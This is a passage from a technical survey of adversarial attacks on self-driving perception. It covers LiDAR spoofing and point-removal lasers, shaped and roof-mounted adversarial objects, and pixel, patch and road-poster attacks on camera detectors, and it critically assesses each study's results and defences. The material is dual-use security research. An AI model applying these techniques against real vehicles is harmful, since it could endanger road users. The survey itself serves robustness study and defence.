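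The small losses are more likely due to how Chandorkar and colleagues ran the attack. They attribute the losses to the detectors' resistance to a "universal noise pattern", but LiDAttack, as Chen and colleagues describe it, has no such pattern. It searches for new points for each target, and these stop working when the target turns. If the 2026 tests reused one set of points for many objects, the attack would probably fail. The full search is also slow, since 20 candidates over 1,000 generations require 20,000 runs of the detector. At PointPillars' 62 scans a second, that takes more than five minutes per object, not counting the simulated annealing. If the tests attacked only some of the objects or stopped the search early to save time, AP would also stay almost unchanged.

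The 2.6% figure is therefore weak evidence that detectors resist black-box attacks. Chen and colleagues also tested the attack outside simulation. They 3D-printed shapes no more than 20 cm across from the points that the search had found, placed them next to indoor targets and scanned the scene with a real LiDAR. PointPillars misclassified the target 90% of the time, compared with 10% when a flowerpot replaced the printed shape and 15% when a box did.

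## Physical attacks on LiDAR: objects and lasers

An attacker needs access to the car's computer to edit a recorded point cloud, as Modas, Sanchez-Matilla and colleagues (2020) point out in *Towards Robust Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles*. An attacker on the road must instead change what the sensor measures, by placing an object in the scene or aiming a laser at the sensor. Both are harder than editing a file, and published success rates depend heavily on how much of that difficulty the test included.

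### What an attacker can change on a road

Unlike a digital attacker, an attacker on the road can only move points along their beams or remove them. An object also occludes what is behind it, so each point it adds replaces one from the surface behind. The attacker cannot choose these points independently because they all lie on the object's surface.

For a laser attack, the number of points matters more. A real car just ahead returns about 2,000 points, while the lasers in early studies could add only 10 to 200. The laser also has to hit a small, moving sensor. From 110 m away, a beam aimed one degree off misses by 1.9 m.

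An attack that hides something also has to keep working over many scans. A car approaching a pedestrian at 60 km/h takes three seconds to go from 70 m away to 20 m away. A LiDAR that scans ten times a second makes 30 scans in that time, and the car may brake even if the detector finds the pedestrian in only a few of them. An adversarial object stays in place and needs no aiming, but its shape has to work from every distance and angle along the car's approach.

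### Shaping an object through a simulated LiDAR

Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Objects Against LiDAR-Based Autonomous Driving Systems*, designed objects that a detector would miss. They started with a cube and placed it in a real LiDAR scan by simulation. The simulator calculates where each beam would hit the object and deletes the background points behind it. The detector then processes the scan, and the gradient of its output shows how to reshape the surface to lower its confidence. Repeating this many times gives the shape S that minimises

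average over t of H(M(R(t(S)))) + λ × D(S)

Here t is a position and orientation of the object, R is the simulated LiDAR, M is the detector and H is its confidence that something is there. D is large if the surface is rough or far from the original shape, and λ is its weight. Averaging over t keeps the attack from depending on one exact viewpoint.

The attack targeted the detection software in Apollo, Baidu's driving platform. Apollo counts the points in each cell of a grid, and a count changes only in whole steps, so it has no useful gradient. Voxel borders cause the same problem for digital attacks. Cao and colleagues solved this problem by replacing the count with a smooth approximation while they optimised the object's shape.

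In simulation, Apollo missed 50 cm objects in 32 of 45 tests (71%) and 75 cm objects in 23 of 45 (51%). With a black-box search, which tried random changes and kept the best, the miss rates were 62% for the smaller objects and 36% for the larger ones. Larger objects may be harder to hide because more beams hit them.

Cao and colleagues then 3D-printed an object and recorded it with a LiDAR on a passing car. Apollo missed it in all 36 frames, but detected a plain box of similar size in 12 of 18. The shape seems to matter, though Apollo also missed the box in a third of its frames. Successive frames are very similar, so these 36 misses are much weaker evidence than misses in 36 separate trials would be.

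### Hiding a car with an object on its roof

A small object that hides itself is a limited threat. In *Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection*, Tu and colleagues looked for an object that would hide the whole car beneath it. They optimised a single shape over all the cars in KITTI's training data, so that it would work on any car, and tested it on 6,544 cars in the validation data. These are the shares of previously detected cars that the object hid:

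| Detector | Cars hidden |
|---|---|
| PIXOR, recording point density | 80.9% |
| PIXOR, recording only whether a voxel is occupied | 77.3% |
| PointPillars | 57.5% |
| PointRCNN | 32.3% |

PIXOR detects objects in a bird's-eye-view grid of voxels. The often-quoted success rate of 80% applies only to PIXOR, and each figure in the table is for an object optimised against the detector being tested. The object made for the standard PIXOR hid only 8.2% of cars from PointPillars, while the one made for PointPillars hid 54.9% from PIXOR.

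Tu and colleagues also tested a version of PIXOR that had the same backbone but used the pillar features of PointPillars instead of voxels, and it resisted the attack much better. This is stronger evidence about pillars than most comparisons of detectors, because only one part of the design changed. The result contrasts with the digital attacks, in which added points harmed PointPillars more than any other detector. The attacker may have less room to exploit the pillars with a roof object, because its points all lie on one surface above the car, while digital points can go almost anywhere.

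All these tests were simulations, and nobody in the study printed the object or drove past it. The simulated beams followed the pattern of the LiDAR that recorded KITTI, and the detectors did not use intensity. The simulator also kept the original points behind the object, which a real sensor would not record, though this probably matters little for an object on a roof.

Everyday roof loads had a similar but weaker effect. An unmodified canoe hid 26.9% of cars from PIXOR, a couch 23.3% and a chair 14.1%. When Tu and colleagues reshaped the couch by at most 3 cm, it hid 68.6%. The unmodified objects are natural perturbations, since people carry furniture and canoes on their cars, and KITTI's training data contain few examples of such loads.

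Tu and colleagues therefore tested a simple defence, retraining PIXOR with random shapes on the roofs of some cars. A new adversarial object optimised against the retrained detector had a success rate of 14.4%, down from 77.3%. AP on ordinary KITTI data rose slightly, from 74.37 to 74.92. Adversarial training, which used shapes optimised during training, lowered the success rate further, to 10.8%, with an AP of 73.97. Since random shapes accounted for most of the improvement, much of the original weakness probably came from PIXOR's lack of training on roof loads. Both defences were incomplete, as a reshaped canoe still hid almost a fifth of cars from each retrained detector.

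### Lasers that add false points

An attacker can deliberately cause the same error as crosstalk, by firing pulses that the sensor takes for its own echoes. The sensor calculates a point's distance as

d = c × t / 2

Here c is the speed of light and t is the time between sending a pulse and receiving light back, so changing the arrival time by 10 nanoseconds moves the point by 1.5 m.

*Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) describes the early development of these attacks, known as laser spoofing. In 2015, researchers relayed a LiDAR's pulses back to it, which created false points but could not place them closer to the sensor than the attacker was. Later attackers predicted the sensor's pulses, which let them put points almost anywhere along a beam, even just in front of the car.

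Attackers still controlled too few points to form a complete car. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) therefore used optimisation to find small sets of points that a detector would mistake for an object. Modas and colleagues give the attack's success rate as 75% for a false obstacle 5 m ahead of the car. Such attacks exploit weaknesses in both the detector and the sensor.

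Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, showed that an attacker may not need to exploit a weakness in the detector. With a better laser, they added more than 6,000 points to the scan of a Velodyne VLP-16, an older 16-beam LiDAR, and could form the shapes of cars and people. A defence that rejects cars with suspiciously few points would not stop this attack. The added points were misplaced relative to each other by about 10 cm within a scan, and the pattern shifted by about 35 cm from one scan to the next.

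Nearly all earlier work had used the VLP-16, but when Sato and colleagues measured injection on seven LiDARs, it was the only one on which they could draw a chosen pattern of false points. Another older model fires two beams at once, so its false points always appeared in pairs at the same distance. The five newer models had features that made their pulses unpredictable.

### Randomised timing and coded pulses

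Newer LiDARs vary the time between pulses (timing randomisation) or give their pulses a pattern that the sensor checks when the light returns (pulse fingerprinting). *Navigating Threats* compares nine models, and none of the three older ones has either feature. Manufacturers introduced these features to stop nearby LiDARs from interfering with one another, not to stop attackers.

Timing randomisation scatters false points along their beams, because the attacker no longer knows when the sensor will fire. The typical error ranged from 1.5 m to 110 m across the sensor models Sato and colleagues measured. One sensor still recorded 19,182 false points, almost three times as many as the VLP-16, but the attacker could not arrange them into a car. The number of injected points is therefore a poor measure of whether an attacker can create a false object.

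To test the effect on detectors, Sato and colleagues modelled each injected point as

x′ = x + (e_random + e_point + e_scan) × x/‖x‖

Here x is the position the attacker wants and x/‖x‖ is the direction of the beam, so all errors move the point along the beam. The errors come from the sensor's random timing, the aim at each point, and the shift of the whole pattern between scans.

They used this model to inject a car at 15 distances in a KITTI scene. Without randomisation, detectors trained on KITTI reported the car at least 80% of the time. With randomisation, the attack's average success rate was at most 34% for most detectors.

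PointPillars trained on nuScenes was an exception, since randomisation did not lower the attack's success against it. This detector also detected a car when only ten of the injected points remained. However, the test counted any box that overlapped the false car's location, however slightly, as a success, and the data came from a different LiDAR than the detector's training data. Some of these successes may therefore be false boxes that the injected shape did little to cause.

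In these measurements, the one LiDAR model with pulse fingerprinting accepted only 113 false points. Sato and colleagues simulated this defence by keeping 100 random points of the injected car, and the attack's success rate fell by only 3% on average. Their assumption favours the attacker, because the sensor accepted about 2% of the false points within the attacked area, which would leave roughly 40 points of a 2,000-point car. But the defence became clearly effective only when ten points remained, so the conclusion that this fingerprint was too simple probably still holds.

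### Removing real points

Hiding an object requires less control than creating a fake one. In some attacks, the attacker predicts the scan and moves an object's points far away, or so close that the sensor discards them. Timing randomisation defeats these attacks. Sato and colleagues introduced the high-frequency removal (HFR) attack, which requires no prediction. It floods the sensor with pulses, so false returns mask the real echoes and the object's points scatter to random distances. The attack removed more than 5,000 points from a 10 by 10 m area, enough to hide five cars.

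Two papers seem to disagree about pulse randomisation because one considers attacks that add points and the other considers attacks that remove them. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026), which attacks the software that works out a vehicle's position, calls randomisation an effective defence against injected points. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) says that neither randomisation nor fingerprinting is enough to prevent serious failures, such as missing a pedestrian. That claim concerns HFR, which removes points, so the measurements are consistent with both papers.

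Fingerprinting obstructs HFR because most of the attacker's pulses lack the right pattern. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues found in 2025 that HFR removed no more than about 20% of the points on two fingerprinting LiDARs, although it fully defeated a third with a simpler pattern. They designed an adaptive version that uses knowledge of the sensor's scan to concentrate the attack on one part of it. Within an area 20 degrees wide, this version removed 100% and 96% of the points on the first two sensors. In a stationary outdoor test, it prevented Apollo's version of PointPillars from detecting a car 12 m away 98% of the time.

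### Do laser attacks work at driving speed?

Modas and colleagues noted in 2020 that attacks with devices depend on the vehicle's speed, the range and the precision of the equipment. Tests at the time gave little reason to worry about a car in traffic. A survey by Sato and colleagues reports that before 2025 no physical test had worked from more than 15 m away, and the fastest car approaching an attacker in these tests was moving at 5 km/h.

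Their own tests took place on a private road. A car with a LiDAR on its roof approached a pedestrian at up to 60 km/h, while a device at the roadside tracked the sensor from as far away as 110 m. They attacked one LiDAR with timing randomisation and one with fingerprinting, and made four drives at each speed. The table shows the attack's success rate at 60 km/h beside the share of scans in which the detector missed the pedestrian without an attack:

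| Distance to pedestrian | Random timing: attack success | Random timing: missed anyway | Fingerprinting: attack success | Fingerprinting: missed anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 85% | 50% | 27% | 68% |
| 10–20 m | 85% | 0% | 72% | 50% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 0% | 50% | 51% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 0% | 87% | 47% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 11% | 100% | 30% |
| 50–60 m | 100% | 6% | 100% | 0% |
| 60–70 m | 100% | 24% | 100% | 0% |

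The attack works against random timing. Between 10 and 40 m, the detector always found the pedestrian without an attack but almost never did under attack. A car needs about 20 m to brake from 60 km/h, plus the distance it covers before the brakes engage, so a detection at 20 m comes too late. The attack succeeded about as often at 60 km/h as at 10 km/h.

The samples are small. If the LiDAR made ten scans a second, four drives at 60 km/h would give only about 24 scans between 20 and 30 m, and a rate of 96% would mean the detector found the pedestrian in one of them.

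The results for fingerprinting are less convincing at short range. If every scan in which the detector missed the pedestrian counts as a success, the attack had no measurable effect between 20 and 30 m, and within 10 m the detector missed the pedestrian less often under attack than without it. An attack should not improve detection, so the drives with and without it probably differed in some other way.

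Sato and colleagues attribute the drop in success near 20 m to scans in which their device did not pick up the LiDAR's light, and they expect better equipment to fix this. As tested, the attack reliably hid the pedestrian only beyond 40 m. A car that detects the pedestrian at 40 m still has 1.2 seconds to react before it must brake, so fingerprinting may have allowed a late stop instead of a collision. Even without an attack, the detector missed the pedestrian in about half the scans at this range.

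Injecting points also worked at 60 km/h, but only against an older LiDAR with a predictable scan. The attack placed about 1,000 points on a false wall 20 to 30 m ahead. The result is a count of injected points, not of detected objects. Still, a false object may need to last only a few scans to cause hard braking, whereas a removal attack has to keep working.

### From a missed object to a crash

In the fast tests, a person drove the car. To find out whether an attack could cause a crash, Sato and colleagues also attacked a small vehicle that drove itself with Autoware, an open-source driving system. The vehicle stopped 7 m before an inflatable car when there was no attack, but drove into it under HFR. When they injected a fake wall instead, the vehicle stopped and stayed still throughout the attack.

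These tests ran at 5 and 15 km/h, with an older LiDAR and a simple detector that groups nearby points without a neural network. No test in the study combined a newer LiDAR, driving speed and a car that drove itself. The roads were straight and flat, and the attackers knew the height of the sensor. Attackers can aim at a fast, distant car, but the risk to a modern self-driving car in traffic remains uncertain.

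According to *SoK* (2025), a review of sensor attacks on autonomous vehicles, a removal attack can cause a collision only if it continues with little interruption, affects a target close to the car, and the LiDAR outweighs the other sensors when the car combines their data. Measuring the removal rate on the LiDAR alone tests only some of these conditions.

### Making the sensor harder to fool

A more complex pulse pattern would be harder to imitate, but doubling the number of pulses in each measurement doubles the average laser power, which may exceed what is safe for human eyes. Dividing the same power among more pulses instead shortens the sensor's range.

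*A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026) proposes a chip that chooses random parameters for every shot. Its designers assume that the attacker may know how the defence works but cannot predict the parameters. Defending against such an attacker is a stricter standard than preventing accidental interference. *Neural Reconstruction* instead tries to recover the hidden scene from the full waveform, which records all the light received over time, rather than from only the extracted points.

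Recognising an attack should be easier than recovering the scene. The paper on waveforms reports that false points are statistically indistinguishable from real ones in the point cloud. Sato and colleagues still expect that detecting a removal attack "should not be hard", because it leaves a distinctive random pattern. Both claims can be true if each false point looks normal but the points' arrangement does not. The car would then detect that part of the road is hidden, but not what is there.

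Authenticating pulses does not protect against attacks that use physical objects, because the objects reflect the sensor's own light. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) uses mirrors to redirect the beams, which can hide a real obstacle or make a false one appear without a laser or access to the sensor. The study disrupted object detection in Autoware and tested different arrangements of the attack in the CARLA simulator.

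Sato and colleagues suggest that a car should slow down when it detects an attack on its LiDAR. This would make a collision less severe, but it would also let an attacker with a laser slow or stop traffic without hiding any object from the sensor.

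## Camera-only detectors under image corruption and attack

A camera-only detector must infer distances from the image, so snow, darkness or a printed pattern can change where it places an object as well as whether it finds the object. Laser attacks on a LiDAR instead change the distances the sensor measures.

### How a few pixels become several metres

The simplest cue to distance is apparent size. In the pinhole model of a camera,

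depth = f × H / h

Here f is the focal length in pixels, H is the object's real height in metres and h is its height in the image in pixels. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a car 1.5 m high and 30 m away is 50 pixels high. If blur makes it look 48 pixels high, the formula gives a distance of 31.25 m. This 1.25 m error puts the box outside the nuScenes limits of 0.5 and 1 m, even if its size, heading and direction from the camera are perfect.

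The same two pixels matter far more for a distant car:

| True distance | Height in image | Distance inferred if 2 pixels are missing | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 150 pixels | 10.1 m | 0.1 m |
| 30 m | 50 pixels | 31.3 m | 1.3 m |
| 60 m | 25 pixels | 65.2 m | 5.2 m |

Each pixel of error in the car's measured height changes its estimated distance by about depth² / (f × H), where f is the focal length in pixels and H is the car's real height, so doubling the distance roughly quadruples the error. Shrinking the image also increases the error per pixel. The camera-only detector BEVDet usually shrinks images from 1,600 to 704 pixels wide, which leaves the car at 30 m only 22 pixels high, and a one-pixel error then changes its estimated distance by 1.4 m. Misjudging the car's real height adds further error, and a guess that is 10% too tall makes the estimated distance 10% too long.

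Detectors learn to infer depth from size, position on the road and other cues instead of calculating it with this formula. A change to the image can make them misread any of these cues.

BEVDet and its successor BEVDepth predict a depth for every pixel and use it to place the pixel's features in the BEV grid. If the grid's cells are 0.6 m wide, a depth error of 1.25 m moves a car's features by two cells. BEVDepth learns depth from LiDAR measurements during training but uses only cameras at inference.

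DETR3D, BEVFormer and PETR instead look up the image features for positions in 3D space, so they need no depth map. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of 3D Object Detection with Bird's-Eye-View Representations*, give the projection as

p′ = (x/z, y/z)

where x, y and z are the coordinates of a point after multiplication by the camera's projection matrix, and z is its depth. Doubling all three leaves p′ unchanged, so every point along a line of sight leads to the same pixel. These detectors still have to learn which of those points holds the object.

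### Camera results on nuScenes-C

Dong and colleagues found camera-only detectors "extremely vulnerable to image corruptions" on their nuScenes-C benchmark. BEVFormer's average loss is 45%, and its fall to 5.73 mAP in simulated snow is an extreme case.

*BEVHeight++* (2023) lists scores for several detectors under four of the benchmark's object and motion corruptions. BEVFormer has the highest mAP of the older detectors under all four, between 17.6 and 24.7. FCOS3D, which processes each camera image separately, scores between 6.8 and 17.2. But FCOS3D's mAP is only 23.8 on clean data, so its relative loss is close to BEVFormer's, averaging 53% over the four corruptions compared with 51%.

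NDS again makes the damage look smaller than mAP does. Under the worst of the four corruptions for BEVFormer, mAP falls by 58% and NDS by 37%. The largest benchmark of camera-only detectors measures robustness in NDS, so the same caution applies to its percentages.

### RoboBEV

*RoboBEV* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2023) tested 26 camera-only models on simulated corruptions of the nuScenes validation images. Its test set shares the name nuScenes-C with two other benchmarks. The extended version, *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2024), covers 30 camera-only models and adds three fusion detectors.

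The benchmark has eight corruptions at three severities. Four change the light or weather: brightness, darkness, fog and snow. Motion blur and colour quantization, which reduces the number of colours, represent faults in recording. In "camera crash", two, four or five of the car's six cameras stay blank throughout. In "frame lost", each camera may randomly drop out at each moment. Xie, Kong and colleagues chose severities that avoid very large drops in performance, because detectors that have all failed are hard to compare.

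The table shows the percentage of clean NDS that each of five detectors keeps. SOLOFusion is a depth-based detector that combines many past frames.

| Detector | Clean NDS | Camera crash | Motion blur | Darkness | Fog | Snow | Mean of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | 0.422 | 68 | 63 | 66 | 93 | 45 | 71 |
| BEVFormer (base) | 0.517 | 61 | 52 | 49 | 79 | 36 | 60 |
| BEVDet | 0.377 | 66 | 55 | 29 | 65 | 17 | 52 |
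| BEVDepth | 0.406 | 65 | 62 | 43 | 72 | 21 | 57 |
| SOLOFusion (full) | 0.538 | 71 | 68 | 49 | 83 | 26 | 65 |

NDS understates the effect of camera crash because it also measures how accurately the model locates the objects it still detects. On average, 61% of the cameras are blank. If DETR3D lost 61% of its mAP but located the remaining objects as well as before, its NDS would fall by only 25%. It actually falls by 32%, more than the missing views alone would cause.

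The amount a corruption changes an image's pixels does not reliably predict how much it harms detection. Xie, Kong and colleagues compared histograms of pixel values and found that motion blur changes them least, yet it lowers these detectors' NDS by between a third and a half. Extra brightness shifts the histogram much further but lowers DETR3D's NDS by only 5%.

### Depth, pre-training and past frames

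RoboBEV's results support the idea that depth is a weak point. Xie, Kong and colleagues compared BEVDepth's predicted depths on clean and corrupted images. Snow and darkness disturbed these predictions most and also caused the model's largest drops in score. BEVDepth estimates depth better than BEVDet and keeps more of its score under both corruptions.

They also conclude that detectors without explicit depth estimation are more robust. The evidence for this is weaker, because the two groups differ in other ways. Most of the depth-free detectors used larger images and started from the weights of a trained FCOS3D, while most of the depth-based ones did neither. The one depth-free detector without this pre-training, a version of PETR, keeps 61% of its NDS on average. A short-history version of SOLOFusion, which estimates depth, also had no pre-training and used smaller images, and it keeps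 61% as well.

Xie, Kong and colleagues ran a controlled test of pre-training by starting BEVDet from FCOS3D's weights. The share of its clean NDS that BEVDet kept under corruption rose from 53% to 56% overall, although its clean score fell slightly. The share rose from 66% to 80% under colour quantization and from 29% to 37% in darkness, but fell from 64% to 55% in fog and did not improve when cameras failed. Pre-training with parts of the input missing worked better for camera failure. One such method, M-BEV, raised PETR's NDS under camera crash from 0.235 to 0.276.

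Past frames can supply information missing from a damaged image. SOLOFusion keeps 65% of its NDS under camera crash with either its short or its long history alone, and 71% with both. Whether past frames make BEVFormer more robust depends on the measure. Its average NDS under corruption is about 0.31 with past frames and 0.29 without them. But its clean score is also much higher with past frames, so it loses a larger share of its NDS, 40% compared with 31%.

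Newer work tries to improve robustness through training, without changing the detector's design. In *Sparse Recovery Bird's-Eye View Model Soup for Robust Camera-Based 3D Object Detection* (October 2026), Chung, An and colleagues removed different random sets of weights from copies of the detector Fast-BEV, retrained the copies and averaged them into one model. They report up to 33.8% better robustness to corruption and 1.8% better accuracy on clean images.

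### Do simulated images predict real night, rain and snow?

Zhu and colleagues split the real nuScenes validation data by time of day and weather. They tested four of the detectors that RoboBEV covers, with nearly the same clean scores, so the losses in simulated darkness and at real night can be compared:

| Detector | Simulated darkness, NDS lost | Real night, NDS lost | Real night, mAP lost |
|---|---|---|---|
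| DETR3D | 34% | 46% | 54% |
| BEVFormer (small) | 50% | 43% | 46% |
| BEVDepth | 57% | 44% | 61% |
| BEVDet | 71% | 43% | 60% |

The detectors differ widely in simulated darkness, but in real night scenes they lose almost the same share of NDS. The two depth-based detectors have the most trouble in simulated darkness and also at night, at least in mAP. DETR3D does best in simulated darkness but worse than BEVFormer at night.

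Even the comparison using real night recordings does not isolate the effect of darkness. The LiDAR-only CenterPoint lost 45% of its mAP on those recordings, almost as much as BEVFormer's 46%. Most of BEVFormer's loss may therefore come from the places and objects recorded, and the extra loss of the other three detectors is a better estimate of how darkness affects cameras.

Training offers another test, since realistic simulated images should prepare a detector for real conditions. Xie, Kong and colleagues trained FCOS3D only on daytime recordings, with and without simulated corruptions, and tested it at night. They did the same with dry and rainy recordings. Zhu and colleagues' FCOS3D, trained on the standard nuScenes data with night and rain included, shows what real examples achieve. The scores are mAP in per cent:

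| FCOS3D trained on | Day | Night | Dry or sunny | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day only, or dry only | 30.5 | 1.6 | 29.7 | 21.5 |
| The same, plus simulated corruptions | 30.7 | 2.7 | 29.9 | 22.7 |
| All conditions | 30.1 | 13.9 | 29.5 | 30.1 |

Xie, Kong and colleagues emphasise that training on simulated corruptions raised the night-time NDS by 45.8%, from 0.085 to 0.125, and cite this as support for their simulations. However, the simulated images closed only about a tenth of the gap between a detector trained without real night or rain images and one trained with them. The two studies trained their models separately, but the daytime scores are so close that this is unlikely to explain a fivefold difference at night.

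Camera-only detectors do not always lose accuracy in rain. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, all five had the same or slightly higher mAP in the rainy recordings than in the sunny ones, though those recordings may contain little heavy rain. *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion* (2025) cites earlier work in which dirt, raindrops and fog obstructing the camera clearly degraded BEV perception. RoboBEV's eight corruptions do not include this kind of obstruction.

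nuScenes has no snowy recordings, so there is no such check for snow. Xie, Kong and colleagues compared pixel histograms of simulated and real bad weather and found similar trends. Their finding about motion blur weakens this evidence, because histograms are a poor guide to how a detector will perform. *UniDA3D* (2026) warns that synthetic changes to an image can distort the appearance and shape of objects, so the original boxes no longer fit well. BEVFormer's loss in real snow could therefore be much smaller than in the simulation.

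### Attacks on pixels

An attacker can do as much damage as the simulated snow with a change too small to notice. In a white-box, digital attack, Zhu and colleagues changed each colour value by at most 1 on a scale from 0 to 255. Ten steps of projected gradient descent, using BEVFormer's own gradients, reduced its mAP from 37.0 to 6.3.

BEVFormer was the most accurate camera-only detector on clean images and among the least accurate under this attack. To find out why, Zhu and colleagues compared it with DETR3D, which uses the same image backbone but builds no BEV grid. The attack changed the extracted features by nearly the same amount in both (normalized errors of 4.80 and 4.75), so the difference in accuracy had to arise later. They saw strong responses in BEVFormer's grid where there were no objects, and these turned into many false boxes. They argue that a grid covering the whole area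 gives an attacker more empty space to fill. The feature comparison used 200 samples, but the evidence about the grid is mainly visual.

Xie, Li and colleagues (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Camera-based 3D Object Detection*, seem to disagree. They report that BEV-based detectors tend to be more robust than others to one kind of attack. They ran separate attacks on classification, to make the detector assign the wrong class, and on localization, to make it misjudge position, heading and speed. These are the mAP scores in per cent under attacks on pixels, averaged over several numbers of steps:

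| Detector | BEV grid | Classification attack | Localization attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | no | 8.6 | 5.2 |
| BEVDet | yes | 5.6 | 10.6 |
| BEVDepth | yes | 7.3 | 14.6 |
| DETR3D | no | 8.0 | 14.5 |
| BEVFormer (base, single frame) | yes | 6.2 | 8.9 |

### Are bird's-eye-view detectors sturdier?

The disagreement is partly about labels. Xie, Li and colleagues classify DETR3D and PETR as BEV-based because both detectors reason about objects in 3D space, while Zhu and colleagues classify DETR3D as non-BEV. DETR3D outperforms BEVFormer under both attacks in the table, which agrees with Zhu and colleagues' findings regardless of how DETR3D is classified.

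The attacker's aim explains most of the remaining difference. FCOS3D does better than BEVDet and BEVDepth under the classification attack, as in Zhu and colleagues' tests, and worse only under the localization attack. Zhu and colleagues maximised the detector's whole training loss, which covers both classes and boxes, so their attack could succeed by causing misclassifications.

An attacker can choose either aim, so worst-case robustness depends on the more harmful one. Under whichever aim harms it more, each of the five detectors scores between 5.2 and 8.0, with no sign that a BEV grid protects a detector. Xie, Li and colleagues attacked only a small subset of nuScenes to save computing time, so differences of one or two points may be due to chance. AutoPGD, a stronger search, reduced FCOS3D to 5.1, DETR3D to 5.2 and BEVDet to 2.0 in only ten steps.

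The averages also come from weaker attacks than the stated limit of 5 colour levels suggests. Each step moved a value by 0.1, so ten steps could move it by at most 1 from its starting point. Under Zhu and colleagues' single-step attack, some detectors did slightly better when the limit rose to 4 or 8. This is a sign of a poor search, and it also appeared in SECOND's results on LiDAR data.

The evidence for BEV detectors is stronger under natural corruptions. Zhu and colleagues applied 12 kinds of noise, blur and digital distortion, and FCOS3D kept an average of 27% of its mAP while BEVDet kept 46%, though both score about 29 on clean images. But BEVDet's smaller images probably helped it. Pixelating the images cut FCOS3D's mAP from 29.8 to 11.3 and BEVDet's only from 29.2 to 28.2, and shrinking an image removes this kind of fine damage. Zhu and colleagues tested the effect of image size and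 found that it did not change their conclusions. DETR3D and BEVFormer, which are more alike than FCOS3D and BEVDet, kept 62% and 64%, so the BEV grid itself seems to add little robustness.

Good depth estimates help against attacks as well as corruption. Averaged over the white-box attacks, BEVDepth's NDS was 40% higher than BEVDet's, and Xie, Li and colleagues describe the depth module as the only difference between the two models.

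### Patches that stay on the object

Changing every pixel is impractical on a road, so researchers also test adversarial patches, which are patterns that cover a small part of an object. In most tests, they digitally paste a flat patch onto each image. A real sticker would look different from each camera, but its pattern would stay the same from one frame to the next.

Zhu and colleagues therefore placed patches in 3D space. They chose a position on the object, projected the patch's four corners into each camera image with the projection above, and warped the pattern to fit. They tested two cases. For objects that two neighbouring cameras both see, they optimised a new patch in every frame. For whole scenes, each object had to keep one patch throughout. The table gives NDS in per cent without a patch and with patches at their 10% size setting:

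| Detector | New patch in every frame | One patch for the whole scene |
|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | 32.5 → 17.5 | 37.7 → 15.3 |
| BEVDet | 33.8 → 6.2 | 37.2 → 5.9 |
| BEVDepth | 37.7 → 8.8 | 40.4 → 8.7 |
| DETR3D | 39.1 → 10.3 | 42.2 → 23.2 |
| BEVFormer | 45.0 → 9.6 | 47.9 → 29.0 |

The more realistic restriction makes the attack much weaker against BEVFormer, which keeps 61% of its NDS instead of 21%. Zhu and colleagues attribute its lead over DETR3D to its use of past frames, because a fixed pattern has to fool the detector on those frames as well as the current one. Past frames can explain only a small part of BEVFormer's improvement, because DETR3D doesn't use them and still goes from 26% to 55%. BEVDet and BEVDepth gain nothing from the restriction.

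Xie, Li and colleagues found that using past frames can also make a detector more vulnerable. When they attacked every frame separately, BEVFormer's NDS was 0.145 with past frames and 0.159 without them, because errors built up in the stored features. When they attacked only the current frame, BEVDepth scored 0.214 with a clean earlier frame and 0.149 without one. A sticker on a parked car would stay visible for most of a vehicle's approach, so the earlier frame would usually contain it too.

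An attacker may not need access to the target detector. Xie, Li and colleagues optimised a single patch on FCOS3D and applied it to other detectors and new images. PETR's mAP was more than 70% lower with this patch than with a random patch of the same size. Patches optimised on BEVDet and BEVDepth transferred poorly. Both studies used only digital patches.

### AdvRoad: objects that are not there

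A flat poster is enough to make a detector report a car on an empty road, whereas hiding a real car usually requires access to it. The false detection may cause sudden braking. An earlier attack, AdvPoster, used posters with conspicuous patterns. *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) presented AdvRoad, which produces posters that resemble the road surface.

AdvRoad trains a generator to make posters that look like road surface but that the target detector reports as vehicles. Another network compares the posters with more than 2,000 drone photographs of real road and penalises differences, while the detector's loss rewards false vehicle detections. A further search then adjusts the poster to a particular scene. Training and search both render the poster at many positions on the road, so that the effect does not depend on one exact viewpoint.

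In the digital tests, Wang and colleagues placed 2 by 4 m posters in nuScenes images, 7 to 10 m from the car, and made 2,000 such placements per detector. An attack succeeded if the detector reported an object within 2 m of the poster's centre with a confidence above 0.1. The table shows success rates in per cent for AdvRoad, AdvPoster and a photograph of a real vehicle, laid flat on the road. ResNet50 and Swin are the networks that process the images.

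| Detector | AdvRoad | AdvPoster | Photograph of a vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVDet, ResNet50 | 62.6 | 91.0 | 30.4 |
| BEVDet, Swin | 60.2 | 91.8 | 25.7 |
| BEVDet4D, ResNet50 | 49.1 | 86.9 | 45.1 |
| BEVDet4D, Swin | 39.1 | 92.7 | 23.4 |
| BEVFormer, ResNet50 | 44.5 | 82.6 | 6.3 |
| BEVFormer, Swin | 37.3 | 83.9 | 20.9 |

Without a poster, the rate was at most 1.5%. The result for the photographs is perhaps more informative, because nobody optimised them. BEVDet4D, a version of BEVDet that uses past frames, detected a flat picture as a vehicle in almost half the tests, where a sensor that measured distance would detect only road.

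Camouflaged posters succeed less often but are harder to defend against. After Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the detectors on examples of each attack, AdvPoster worked less than 2% of the time, while the camouflaged attack, AdvRoad, worked about 20% of the time because its generator can keep producing new patterns. However, AdvRoad's success depends heavily on the attacker knowing the target detector. Posters made for BEVFormer succeeded as little as 2.4% of the time against the BEVDet family.

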